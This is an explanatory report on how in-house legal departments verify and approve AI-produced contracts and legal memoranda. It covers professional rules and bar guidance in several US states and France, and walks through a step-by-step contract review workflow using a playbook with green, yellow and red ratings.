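# How legal departments review and approve AI-produced contracts and legal analysis

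## What is a legal department approving when it approves AI-produced work?

A legal department consists of a company's in-house lawyers and their staff, usually led by a general counsel or chief legal officer. These departments have recently begun to use artificial intelligence to draft contracts, review drafts from other companies, and answer legal questions. The common safeguard is to have a licensed lawyer make the final decision. But a contract needs decisions from several people before it binds a company, and the lawyer makes only some of them.

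### The company as client

Contracts are one part of a legal department's work. In FTI Technology's *The Seventh Annual General Counsel Report* (2026), general counsel also reported growing demand for help with privacy notices, data breaches, lawsuits, stolen intellectual property and general business advice. The requests come from business units, the parts of the company outside the legal department, such as sales, procurement and human resources.

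The lawyer's client is the company, not the people who make those requests. In the United States, each state or district adopts its own professional rules for lawyers. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.13*, a lawyer employed by an organization represents the organization, "acting through its duly authorized constituents". Constituents are the officers, employees, directors and shareholders through whom a company acts. A sales manager who asks for a contract speaks for the company within the limits of her job. If her interests diverge from the company's, the lawyer still represents the company.

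A contract typically starts with an intake form, on which the business unit states the other party, what is being sold and the price. The legal department either drafts the contract from a company template or reviews the other party's draft, often using a playbook (a written list of the terms the company prefers, accepts and refuses). The two sides trade marked-up versions until they agree. Managers approve the deal, someone with the power to bind the company signs, and the company files the signed copy.

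This work takes time, and much of AI's appeal is that it could reduce that time. Box's *Corporate legal teams are using AI, but governance is a step behind* reports that the company's own lawyers take up to eight hours to review one services agreement drafted by a customer. Box, which sells document storage and AI software, hopes to cut that to one hour and describes the project as still under way.

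### What the AI produces

Generative AI is software that produces new text in response to a request, or prompt. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and it composes answers by continuing the language patterns it learned from them. This process does not guarantee that an answer is true. *Types of gen AI and responsible use in law*, a page from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, warns that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini may give inaccurate information.

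Lawyers call the resulting errors hallucinations. The best-known kind is a citation to a court case that does not exist. Vendors and researchers disagree about how much else the word covers. In material from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, a lawyers' group in northern New York, a representative of the research company LexisNexis treats a citation as free of hallucination if it links to a real document. A Stanford study counts any incorrect or misleading information that a tool generates. The difference matters to reviewers because a real case may have held the opposite of what the AI wrote about it.

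A legal department meets AI's first pass, the version that no lawyer has yet looked at, in one of three forms.

When AI drafts a whole contract from a prompt or an intake form, the lawyer who approves it is responsible for omissions as well as wording. A draft can read well and still lack the clause that lets the company end the contract when the customer stops paying.

In a marked-up review, the tool edits and comments on the other party's text, and the lawyer sees the changes in colour. The unmarked clauses need as much thought as the marked ones, because a hurried reader will assume that an unmarked clause is acceptable when the tool may have missed it.

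The last form is an answer or memorandum on a legal question, such as whether the company may record its calls with customers in California. Nobody signs it, and a manager may act on it the same afternoon, so it is harder to tell later when, or whether, a lawyer approved it. Outside law firms also send such memoranda, so the department can approve AI-produced analysis unknowingly. Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms* covers a survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel and Everlaw, a software vendor, in which 59% of respondents did not know whether their law firms used generative AI on their matters.

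Agentic AI carries out several steps in a row without a fresh prompt for each. Box's examples from contract work are agents that extract details from intake forms, identify high-risk clauses and track who has signed. Generative AI on its own produces a document and takes no further action, so a lawyer can review the document before it is used. If the lawyer reviews an agent's work only at the end, the agent may already have sent the draft to the other side or changed a record.

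### Legal approval, business approval and signature

People in companies often say that a contract "is approved" without saying who approved it or for what. The phrase can refer to three different decisions. Legal approval is a licensed lawyer's decision that a document or analysis is legally fit to be relied on. Business approval is a manager's decision that the company wants the deal and accepts its remaining risks. Signature binds the company, provided that the company has granted the signer signing authority.

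Suppose a company sells software for $200,000 a year, and a large customer insists on using its own draft of the contract. The draft includes a liability cap, which limits what the company can recover from the customer to one year's fees if something goes wrong. An AI tool flags the clause. The company's lawyer reviews it and advises that the cap is too low, because the customer will hold some of the company's source code and a leak could cost $5 million. The sales director replies that the customer won't move and that the account is worth the risk, and a vice-president signs the contract.

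The lawyer decided what the clause means, whether a court would probably enforce it, and whether the company can lawfully agree to it. She also gave her opinion of the risk, but only as advice. The sales director decided that the company wants the deal despite a possible unrecoverable loss of $4.8 million. The vice-president bound the company by signing, but added no new view of the law or the price.

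A lawyer can object to a term in a contract and still approve the contract, because a contract with a bad term can be legally fit. It is fit if it is valid, it breaks no law, and the people who have to decide on it know what it does. If the lawyer cleared the document with her warning attached, she approved it. If she wrote "the cap is too low" and then heard nothing more, the file doesn't show whether she approved it. A company that wants to know later who decided what should require her to state whether she approves the contract.

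The professional rules leave the commercial decision to the business side, which includes the sales director. Under the official comment to the D.C. rule, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes in the same words, a lawyer must ordinarily accept the decisions that constituents make for the organization, even when she doubts their prudence. Decisions about policy and operations, including those that carry serious risk, are not as such her province. The Massachusetts rule on dividing authority between lawyer and client, *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2*, gives the client ultimate authority over the purposes of the lawyer's work. Chandler's *The client's case*, in the Michigan Bar Journal, describes the lawyer's job as to counsel, inform and represent, "not to control".

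The words "duly authorized" mean that the sales director speaks for the company only within the authority it has given him. If that authority stops at $1 million of exposure and he accepts a $4.8 million gap, the lawyer still doesn't have the client's decision. Even when he does have the authority, the D.C. comment lets the lawyer take the matter to higher levels of the organization, up to the highest, if she reasonably believes it is important enough. She may do this whether or not the rule requires it.

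"The lawyer makes the final call" can mean that no contract is signed until a lawyer has decided that it is legally fit, and that nobody in sales overrules her on what a clause means. But her licence does not give her a veto over a lawful bargain that she thinks unwise. A company may choose to give her one, for example by forbidding any cap below $1 million without the general counsel's consent. The general counsel then exercises a business power that the company has given her and can take back.

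General counsel are probably taking on business roles more often, which makes legal approval easier to confuse with commercial approval. FTI Consulting's *2026 ACC Chief Legal Officers Survey* (2026), with responses from 1,049 chief legal officers in 43 countries, describes the role shifting from specialized legal adviser to business strategist and technology leader. A general counsel with both roles may settle the legal and commercial questions in a single email, but the questions are still separate, and only the legal one requires a licence to practise law.

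The answer changes if the problem is illegality. Suppose the contract required the company to ship goods to a buyer under government sanctions. The sales director could not settle the matter by accepting the risk. Under the D.C. rule, a lawyer must do what is reasonably necessary in the company's interest if she knows that an employee intends to break the law in a way that would count as the company's own violation and is likely to cause the company substantial injury. Ordinarily that means referring the matter upward, if necessary to the board of directors. The Massachusetts rule separately forbids her to assist conduct that she knows is criminal or fraudulent. A lawyer who refuses on this ground is doing more than giving advice, because she may not help the company go ahead.

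AI is used before any of these decisions are made, and an error at that stage affects all of them because business approvals depend on an accurate legal description. Suppose the tool had reported that source code leaks fell outside the cap, when the customer's latest revision had quietly deleted that exception. The lawyer relies on the report and raises no objection. The sales director approves a deal he believes carries little risk, and the vice-president signs it. Each of them has the authority to decide, but the director never weighs the $4.8 million because nobody has told him about it.

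### Reading, verification and approval

A lawyer who has "looked at" an AI tool's work may have read it, verified it or approved it. Reading means going through the text and asking whether it makes sense. Verification means checking the text against the source document, the law or the facts. Approval means deciding to let other people rely on it. A lawyer can approve work she has only read, perhaps because she is tired, or withhold approval after verifying every line.

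Reading the output is a weak test of generative AI in particular, because these tools write fluently whether or not they are right. Trainees who misunderstand a contract often write about it clumsily or hesitantly, which makes their mistakes much easier to notice than those in an AI summary.

Lawyers verify each kind of output differently. For a drafted contract, they compare the parties, prices, dates and obligations with what the business unit agreed, and the clauses with the company's template. For a marked-up review, they read the other party's full text, including the clauses the tool did not mark. For a legal answer, they open each case or statute the tool cites and check that it exists, supports the point and is still good law. The LexisNexis representative's standard, a link to a real document, confirms that the source exists but not that it supports the point or is still good law.

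Someone other than the approving lawyer can do much of this checking; a paralegal, for example, can confirm that a price matches the order form. The approval must come from the lawyer. Kansas Courts' *Rule 2.1 Advisor* requires lawyers to exercise independent professional judgment and give candid advice, and a lawyer who passes on a tool's conclusion unexamined does neither. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) discusses other duties that apply when lawyers use such tools, including competence and protecting client information.

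In FTI Technology's report, general counsel's leading concern about generative AI was undetected hallucinations and inaccurate results, at about 41%. One interviewee was comfortable with every use on the list, but only with full human oversight. The interviewee did not define oversight, and a department could use the word to mean only reading the work.

### How many departments use AI

The most widely quoted figure for generative AI use in legal departments comes from the annual General Counsel Report, which the business consultancy FTI Consulting publishes with Relativity, a legal software company. FTI's *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026) reports that 87% of general counsel say their teams use generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. Its *Majority of General Counsel Indicate Openness to Using AI* (2025) confirms the 44% and gives 28% for 2024 and 20% for 2023.

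Both publishers sell technology services to legal departments, and the 87% may rest on few people. The 2026 edition draws on 30 interviews from September 2025 and a separate survey of 224 general counsel and chief legal officers, and FTI Consulting does not state which group produced the number. The percentages suggest it was the interviews. Of 30 people, 26 would make 87%, and most of the other published percentages also match whole numbers of people (83% is 25, 63% is 19, 37% is 11). A few do not, such as the 39% who call AI a strategic priority. Relativity's *The Seventh Annual General Counsel Report* (2026) describes this part of the study as "informed by in-depth interviews", and Relativity's *The General Counsel Report 2025* (2025), the edition with the 44% figure, presents the insights of 34 general counsel, of whom 15 would make 44%.

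If the groups were that small, and if they were random samples (which nobody claims they were), the true share could be anywhere from about 70% to 95% in 2026 and from about 29% to 61% a year earlier. Those ranges would still support a large rise, but not the claim that use almost exactly doubled.

Bloomberg Law's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026) reports on a larger survey by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, with a narrower question. Of the more than 400 general counsel and in-house litigation staff surveyed in the United States, 64% used customized generative AI, up three points in a year. This figure and the 87% can both be right, because a department that only uses an off-the-shelf chatbot would count towards the 87% but not the 64%.

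"Use" also includes much work that no lawyer would need to approve. Summarization was the most common use in the General Counsel Report, with 83% using AI for it or experimenting with it. The Global Legal Post's *Number of legal departments using Gen AI almost doubles in a year* (2026) also reports 70% for general queries, 67% for meeting notes, and 63% for finding particular clauses in contracts. First-pass review, which can mean sorting documents in lawsuits as well as reviewing contracts, stood at 37%. Far fewer respondents were confident in AI for work that does need legal approval, with 23% extremely comfortable with generative AI for drafting contracts, 20% for analysing or reviewing them, and 13% for writing memoranda.

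## What do the rules for lawyers require before AI work is relied on?

A lawyer who approves an AI-drafted contract has the same professional duties as if she had written it herself. Those duties predate generative AI, and bar associations have spent the past few years explaining how they apply to it. Much of that guidance is advice, so a legal department has to distinguish what the rules require from what bar associations recommend.

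The starting point is the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They bind lawyers only once a state adopts them, usually through its highest court and often with changes. A lawyer who breaks an adopted rule can lose her licence. Bar associations also issue ethics opinions and guidance on how the rules apply in particular situations. These aren't binding as the rules are, but a lawyer who ignores one will find it harder to show that she acted reasonably. Legislatures can also regulate lawyers by statute, as California did in September 2026.

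### How the rules reach a legal department

Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, which means the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" for the work. An official comment adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted software licence therefore needs to know enough about software licences to notice a missing clause, and enough about the tool to know what it tends to omit.

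Rules 5.1 and 5.3 concern other people's work. Rule 5.1 requires the lawyers who manage a firm to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 sets a similar duty regarding nonlawyers whom a lawyer employs, retains or works with, such as paralegals and outside document services. Under both rules, a lawyer who directly supervises someone must also make reasonable efforts to keep that person's conduct in line with professional duties.

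Both rules apply to a "law firm", which Model Rule 1.0(c) defines to include lawyers employed in the legal department of a corporation or other organization. According to a comment on that rule, there is ordinarily no question that the members of a law department form a firm, although it may be unclear whether they also represent a subsidiary. A comment on Rule 5.1 lists lawyers who manage a law department among those with managerial duties. In a state that has adopted these provisions, the general counsel has the duties of a managing partner.

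Suppose a contract manager in a legal department, who is not a lawyer, runs customers' drafts through an AI tool and sends the marked-up versions straight back. The general counsel may never see these contracts, but she is responsible for having measures in place, such as a rule on which markups a lawyer must see before they go out. The lawyer who supervises the contract manager must make reasonable efforts to ensure that he follows the rule. If that lawyer learns, while there is still time to correct it, that he has sent a customer a markup with a serious legal error, and does nothing, she can be responsible for his conduct as well as her own.

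The rules require reasonable efforts, so one missed clause doesn't prove a violation. A department with no measures in place could be in breach even if it has never had an error.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, its first ethics opinion on the subject (LawNext, *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI*, 2024). Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but they need not become experts in the technology.

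The opinion allows a lawyer to use AI output as a starting point, but she may not rely on a tool alone to give a client legal advice, negotiate a client's claims or do other work that calls for her personal judgment. For example, a tool can propose a fallback position on a liability cap, but a lawyer has to decide whether it is legally sound before the company relies on it. The amount of verification required depends on the tool and the task, which leaves room for dispute about how much is enough.

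Under the opinion's reading of Rules 5.1 and 5.3, managers must set clear policies on which uses of generative AI the firm permits. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff comply, and must see that they are trained. The training could cover how the technology works, where it fails, and how to handle confidential data. LawNext also notes a duty to ensure that outside providers meet confidentiality and professional standards. An email telling staff to "use AI responsibly" would hardly count as a clear policy, because a contract manager couldn't tell from it whether he may upload a customer's draft.

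Some of the opinion applies less directly to companies. It calls for lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into an AI tool that learns from user input. A legal department's client is its employer, so the consent must come from someone authorized to give it for the company. The part on fees matters mainly when the department hires outside lawyers. Those who bill by the hour may charge for the time they spend using an AI tool, but not for the time it saves them.

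Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that the ABA's opinion does not bind lawyers. State bars have still built on it.

### California's guidance, statute and proposed comments

California has gone further than the ABA, in documents that differ in legal force. According to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), the state's Supreme Court started the rulemaking with a letter of August 22, 2025. The court asked the State Bar to consider moving principles from its 2023 AI guidance into the formal rules and issuing guidance on agentic AI.

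In May 2026, the State Bar of California's trustees approved *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agentic system make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice or act in a representative capacity "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review". In contract work, substantive legal determinations surely include deciding whether an indemnity is enforceable and exclude copying the customer's address from an intake form. Many tasks fall between these, such as classifying a changed clause as "minor". The State Bar also doesn't define "meaningful".

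A lawyer also must not let an agent send client information to outsiders on its own, through automated messages or data transfers, without appropriate safeguards and human review. This limit applies when an agent emails a marked-up contract to the other side in a negotiation, because the markup shows what the company wants and what it will refuse.

The State Bar of California requires more oversight as a system becomes more autonomous, and it asks lawyers to reassess a tool periodically because updates can change how it behaves. It also makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Read literally, this means a lawyer must approve every nondisclosure agreement an AI agent handles, even a routine one. The passages on scaling oversight suggest a more flexible reading, and the text doesn't make clear which is right.

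The document uses the word "must" throughout, but it is guidance. A lawyer would face discipline for breaching one of the rules it interprets, such as the duty of competence, rather than for breaching the guidance itself.

California's Senate Bill 574, signed on September 30, 2026, binds attorneys from January 1, 2027. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), says that an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Attorneys who use such tools in legal work must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of the output and to correct errors in any material they use. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) says this duty appears to cover AI output generally, not only court filings. On that reading, it covers a contract markup and a memorandum to the sales director.

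The final text of the law doesn't define "delegate", as Benesch's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) notes. Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) had raised this objection in August, before the bill passed. Suppose a lawyer instructs a tool to accept any liability cap above $1 million and never opens the resulting contracts. She made the general legal decision, but the tool applied it to clauses she hasn't seen, and the statute doesn't settle whether she has delegated the practice of law. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) suggests that AI may assist with drafting and document evaluation as long as attorneys remain responsible for the legal judgment, and that meaningful review at substantive points will matter more than rubber-stamping. This reading is sensible, but no court has endorsed it yet.

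The statute's confidentiality duty could cause legal departments more immediate trouble. An attorney may not enter nonpublic information into a generative AI system unless the only other people with access are ones she has authorized and who have a duty to protect the information. Many companies buy one AI system for everybody. If a lawyer uploads a customer's draft to a workspace that the whole sales team can open, compliance depends on whether she authorized those people and whether they have a duty to protect the draft. A vendor contract that forbids training on the company's data doesn't establish either.

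Legislators were mostly thinking about court cases. Benesch reports that the committee analysis cited both a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were hallucinated and a researcher's catalogue of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI hallucinations. The provisions with the clearest consequences also concern litigation. An attorney must personally verify every citation in a court filing, and law firms are ordinarily jointly responsible when their lawyers fail to do so. Arnold & Porter points out that the general AI duties have no such provision.

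Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology has called the law largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* partly accepts this criticism, but the firm argues that ethics opinions and court orders vary from place to place and are harder to enforce than a statute. For contract work, Stacy is mostly right about substance, since a competent lawyer already had to check what she relied on. But a California attorney can no longer treat verification as only a recommendation in guidance.

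The State Bar's response to the court's letter also includes changes to the official comments on six rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add or revise comments as follows:

| Rule | What the proposed comment covers |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Competence | Professional judgment about all aspects of AI use; verification of authorities that a lawyer cites to clients or other parties |
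| 1.4 Communication | Continuing assessment of what to tell a client about the use of AI |
| 1.6 Confidentiality | Exposure to an AI tool as a way of "revealing" information, if it creates a substantial risk of misuse |
| 3.3 Candour to courts | Verification that cited authorities exist and that the lawyer has not misstated them |
| 5.1 Managing lawyers | Reasonable efforts to establish internal policies on AI |
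| 5.3 Nonlawyer assistants | Instruction and supervision in the use of technology, including AI |

The State Bar's ethics committee narrowed the Rule 1.1 proposal after public comments. LawNext described the first version, which the committee approved in March, as requiring lawyers to verify every AI output. The revised version asks for professional judgment about outputs in general and keeps the specific duty to verify only for cited authorities. The legislature then partly restored the broader duty in SB 574, which requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify outputs of every kind.

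These comments were apparently still proposals in late 2026, after the second round of public comment closed on August 6. The State Bar of California's *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam 2028*, an account of the board's May meeting, says that the board would consider the amendments at a later meeting and that the Supreme Court would have to adopt any change. Even if adopted, the comments would not be a basis for discipline, because California's rules treat comments only as aids to interpretation.

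New York has issued only advice so far. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31, including a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work. The association is voluntary, and the state's courts adopt the binding rules.

### Alabama's checkpoint for agents

The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* gives the most practical advice on agentic AI. It describes an agent that detects a new case file, drafts a response, emails it to the client, enters the deadline in a calendar and updates the case system, all without a lawyer's involvement. Because such an agent can send its draft before a lawyer has seen it, the department has to build a lawyer's review into the process.

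Alabama advises using agents on client matters only with a documented human checkpoint before the agent acts. The department should also state in writing what the agent may do on its own, and audit its activity logs regularly. For a contract agent, the written limits might allow it to extract dates and route drafts to the right lawyer, but require a lawyer's recorded approval before it sends a markup or changes a clause. Without that record, a lawyer who routinely reviews the agent's work can't show later that she reviewed a particular markup or change.

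For AI use in general, the Alabama State Bar recommends recording the tool, the date, the task, the output and the verification steps. It also warns against leaving AI work entirely to nonlawyer staff, who may not recognize a misstatement of law. These are best practices under existing rules, and the bar expressly says they create no new duties. A lawyer who keeps no log doesn't break an Alabama rule for that reason alone, but she could find it harder to show reasonable supervision.

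National Law Review's *Alabama’s New AI Ethical Guidance and Its Impact on Legal Departments* (2026) applies the advice to companies and recommends that a lawyer independently review all AI-generated work before it reaches a client, a court or executive leadership. For a legal department, "client" and "executive leadership" overlap heavily, so the recommendation would cover even a short AI-written answer to a vice-president's question. This is stricter than Rule 5.3, which lets a department choose its own measures if they are reasonable.

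### Is an AI tool an assistant or a vendor's product?

Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers, and its text is about people. Bar authorities disagree about how to fit software into it.

The Alabama State Bar likens AI to a nonlawyer assistant. A lawyer supervises the tool much as she supervises a paralegal, and may be accountable for its errors as she is for her staff's. The comparison is limited because a supervisor can ask a paralegal why he left a clause unmarked and expect him to remember the answer next month, while an AI tool may produce a false explanation and repeat the mistake.

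The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-208, covers chatbots that lawyers use for marketing and taking on new clients. In discussing Rule 5.3, it tells lawyers to ensure that chatbot vendors perform competently and protect confidential information, for example by checking references and security policies. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* concludes that the opinion makes the lawyer responsible for supervising the service provider and does not treat the agent itself as an assistant.

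That summary fits the vendor passage well, but the opinion as a whole is less consistent. The Oregon State Bar later relies on the same rule when it says it is prudent for a lawyer to approve a chatbot's autonomous actions. It also holds lawyers responsible for supervising the accuracy of all work product, including a chatbot's. The two states therefore differ more in their reasoning than in what they would have a careful lawyer do.

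The reason for applying Rule 5.3 still matters when something goes wrong. Suppose an AI review misses that the customer has deleted the exception for source code leaks, and the lawyer approves the contract. If the rule applies because the tool is like an assistant, the main question is how she supervised the review. If it applies because of the vendor, the question is how the department chose and monitored the product. A department could investigate the vendor thoroughly and still let a lawyer approve the review unread. If the department built the tool itself, there may be no outside provider to supervise.

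The State Bar of California relies instead on the duty of competence (Rule 1.1), stating in a footnote that it requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents. This is probably the strongest basis of the three, because nobody has to decide whether software counts as a nonlawyer and the duty applies equally to purchased and home-built tools. Rule 1.1 alone would not clearly oblige a general counsel to write policies for her whole department, but Rule 5.1 already does.

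### Where the professional duties stop

Professional rules for lawyers do not bind other employees. A sales manager who drafts a customer contract with a chatbot and signs it without telling the legal department does not break those rules. The provisions of SB 574 that cover contracts are likewise addressed to "an attorney".

Rule 5.3 doesn't ordinarily require the general counsel to supervise the sales manager either. The rule covers nonlawyers whom a lawyer employs, retains or works with. It covers the contract manager in the earlier example because he works in the legal department under a lawyer's supervision. The sales manager works for the same company, but he reports to the sales director and isn't helping a lawyer do her work. The general counsel can tell him to send his contracts for review only if company policy gives her that power.

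How the rules apply is less clear when the legal department supplies the tool. The Alabama State Bar warns that a law firm may be responsible if a chatbot on its website gives legal advice without a lawyer's review. A legal department that sets up a chatbot to answer sales staff's contract questions is doing something similar for its own client. The sales manager still has no professional duties, but the lawyers who deployed the chatbot do, and those duties apply even though he typed the question.

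The rules for lawyers generally don't require a company to have a lawyer approve its contracts. They govern how a lawyer does the work she is given, and the company decides which work to give her. A legal department can therefore comply with every professional rule while most of the company's AI-drafted contracts go out without a lawyer reviewing them.

Enforcement is also weaker for contracts than for court filings, which judges and opposing lawyers have reason to check. In Ibach v. Stewart, Alabama's highest court dismissed an appeal and ordered sanctions of over $17,000 after an attorney's brief relied on AI-generated authority that did not exist, according to National Law Review. The other party to a contract has no reason to report an error that favours it, and a company that discovers an error may prefer to deal with its own lawyer privately. Disciplinary offices are also busy. California's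 expected more than 24,000 complaints in fiscal year 2026 while its staff shrank, according to the State Bar of California. For a legal department, a bad contract is probably a greater risk than professional discipline.

### What "licensed" means in different places

In the United States, a lawyer needs a licence from at least one state or district to practice. Model Rule 5.5(d) allows a lawyer admitted in one state to work for her employer from an office in another, though many states require her to register. One department may therefore have lawyers who answer to different authorities. The State Bar of California advises lawyers to understand the relevant law of each jurisdiction where they are licensed. A company with a California-licensed lawyer in its Texas office may find it simplest to apply California's AI duties to everyone.

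In France, company lawyers (juristes d'entreprise) don't have to belong to the bar, and a member of the bar (avocat) ordinarily cannot practise as a company's employee. A 1971 statute allows company lawyers to give legal advice and draft contracts for their employer and its corporate group. Their duties come mainly from employment law and company policy, and no bar can suspend them for approving an AI-drafted contract without reading it.

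If an American parent company requires "a licensed lawyer" to approve every AI-drafted contract, its French subsidiary's legal department may have nobody who qualifies. The subsidiary could send each contract to an outside avocat, at considerable cost, or to a colleague in New York who has a licence but may know no French contract law. The parent would do better to define the approver for France by qualification and role, for example a company lawyer with a French law degree whom the general counsel has named. That person would be competent to approve the contracts, but the company would have to supply the supervision and discipline that a bar provides elsewhere.

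## What are the steps from a request to an approved contract or legal answer?

A contract goes through about eight steps between a business unit's request and a signed copy on file. Companies merge or reorder some of these steps, and a draft may return to the lawyer several times during negotiation.

| Step | What enters | Who acts | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A need for a product, service or deal | Employee in the business unit | A completed form with the contract documents attached |
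| Sorting | The form | Legal staff, or software that applies their rules | A risk level and an assigned reviewer |
| First pass | The other party's draft and the playbook | AI tool | Flagged clauses and proposed edits |
| Verification and edits | The tool's report, the full contract and the facts of the deal | Lawyer | A corrected markup for the other party |
| Legal approval | The negotiated text | Lawyer | A stated decision, with any warnings |
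| Business approval | The negotiated text and the lawyer's warnings | Manager responsible for the deal | A decision to go ahead or not |
| Signature | The approved text | Person with signing authority | A binding contract |
| Filing | The signed contract and the approvals | Legal or contracts staff | A searchable copy and a list of deadlines |

Companies seldom publish these procedures in detail. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and sells them to legal departments, is an exception. It has released plugins (packages of written instructions and tools for Claude) and described how its own lawyers use AI. These documents are detailed enough to follow step by step, but they come from a seller and don't include failure rates.

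In a hypothetical example of these steps, a manufacturer of restaurant ovens wants to buy software that records and summarizes its customers' repair calls. A three-year subscription costs $400,000, or about $133,000 a year. The vendor insists on its own terms, which limit its liability to the fees paid in the three months before a claim. The terms also let the vendor use customer data, meaning whatever the manufacturer puts into the system, to "provide and improve the services".

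### Intake and sorting

The manufacturer's customer service manager enters the vendor's name, the price and the start date on the intake form and attaches the vendor's main terms. She answers "no" to the question about whether the vendor will handle personal data, because she thinks of the calls as being about ovens. But the recordings will contain callers' names, voices and phone numbers.

A form gives each request a date and an owner, which a chat message may not. Lawyers at the AI consultancy Provectus write in *How We Scaled Claude Across Our Legal Team* that they take requests as tickets in Jira, a task-tracking program. They also connect Claude to their contract databases and to the software that prepares documents for signature.

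Software can also improve a request before a lawyer receives it. Mark Pike, an associate general counsel at Anthropic, describes a tool that marketing staff use to check their own blog posts. It contains the legal department's past guidance, labels problems as low, medium or high risk, and suggests fixes. The employee then submits a ticket, which goes to the right lawyer with the problems already marked. Pike says he still reads each post.

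Anthropic reports that turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours. This is probably partly because marketing staff now do work that lawyers used to do.

Anthropic's lawyers use a similar process for employees who want to consult for another organization or join a nonprofit board. Claude reads the employee's form, asks for missing information and recommends that the lawyers approve or reject the request. If a tool had asked the customer service manager what callers say in the recordings, she might have corrected her "no".

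The legal department sorts requests by rules it wrote in advance. Suppose the oven manufacturer sends contracts above $250,000 to a lawyer and smaller ones to a contract manager, and adds a privacy lawyer whenever a vendor will handle personal data. The subscription goes to a commercial lawyer because of its price, but no privacy lawyer is added because of the wrong answer on the form. If the form had asked for "contract value" without specifying the total, the manager might have entered $133,000, and the contract would not have gone to any lawyer.

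Anthropic's *Vendor Agreement Review*, a set of instructions for contracts in which the company is usually the buyer, partly addresses this problem. If the contract doesn't state a price, the tool must stop and ask for it before deciding who must approve the contract. But this rule wouldn't make it stop if someone supplied the wrong price.

Price is also an incomplete measure of risk. A free trial of the call software could expose as much customer information as the paid version. Anthropic's *SaaS / Subscription Agreement Review*, which covers online software subscriptions, recommends considering the cost of switching vendors as well as the contract's value. A $5,000-a-year tool with easy substitutes gets a lighter review than a $500,000-a-year platform that the company will build other systems on.

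Some departments let a favourable sorting result end the legal review, especially for nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which are short and often standard. The sample workflow in Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin* has users approve "green" NDAs directly. *Legal*, the product page for the same plugin, advises having licensed attorneys review all outputs. A department can't follow both instructions literally, so it has to decide whether its lawyers may approve such NDAs in advance.

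### The AI's first pass against the playbook

For the oven manufacturer's contract, the tool first loads the playbook and checks whether the company is buying or selling. It reads the whole agreement, looks for any term the company has named a deal-breaker, and then compares each clause with the playbook. For each difference, Anthropic requires an exact quotation from the contract, the playbook's position, a risk rating and replacement wording. The report must also name the person who has to approve, because "escalate to legal" doesn't tell the reader who that is.

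The sample playbook in Anthropic's first legal plugin sets the standard cap on each party's liability at 12 months' fees and allows caps of 6 to 24 months. The tool escalates a limitation of liability clause that has no cap or that makes a party pay for consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as lost profits.

According to the later instructions, the amount is "the least important part of the cap", and the lawyer also has to know which fees count towards the cap, which claims fall outside it, and how the contract treats indirect losses. In the following entry for the oven manufacturer as a buyer, the 6- and 12-month thresholds come from Anthropic's sample, and the other positions are invented.

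| Point | Preferred (green) | Acceptable (yellow) | Unacceptable (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the vendor's cap | 12 months' fees or more | At least 6 months' fees but less than 12 | Less than 6 months' fees |
| Fees that count | Fees paid or payable in the 12 months before the claim | Fees payable for the current contract year | Fees paid in a shorter period, or no definition |
| Claims outside the cap | No limit for data breaches, confidentiality breaches and intellectual property claims | A separate cap of at least three times the annual fees for those claims | One cap for every claim |
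| Indirect losses | Neither party pays them, except the costs of a data breach | Neither party pays them | Only the vendor is protected from paying them |

The entry also needs wording the tool can propose and the name of someone who can allow an exception. At this company, one red point makes the whole clause red, and only the general counsel may accept a red clause.

Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill*, the instructions for the first plugin, defines each colour by the next step. A green clause needs no negotiation. For a yellow clause, the tool drafts an edit and a fallback in case the other party refuses. A red clause needs a senior lawyer, an outside lawyer or a business decision maker. In Anthropic's examples, for a customer whose standard is 12 months, an 18-month cap is green and a 6-month cap is yellow.

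The vendor's three-month cap is therefore red. If the tool applied a seller's playbook by mistake, it might accept the same cap, because a low limit protects the seller. Even the sample's instruction to escalate unlimited liability needs care, since a buyer has little reason to object if only the vendor's liability is unlimited.

The rating also depends on which version of the instructions the department uses. The newer version has four levels of legal risk, with "critical" only for deal-breakers and terms on the company's "never accept" list, and "high" for other terms outside the acceptable range. The lawyer escalates the three-month cap immediately under the older version, but under the newer one she first pushes the vendor to change it and escalates only if the vendor refuses, unless the company has put such caps on its "never accept" list.

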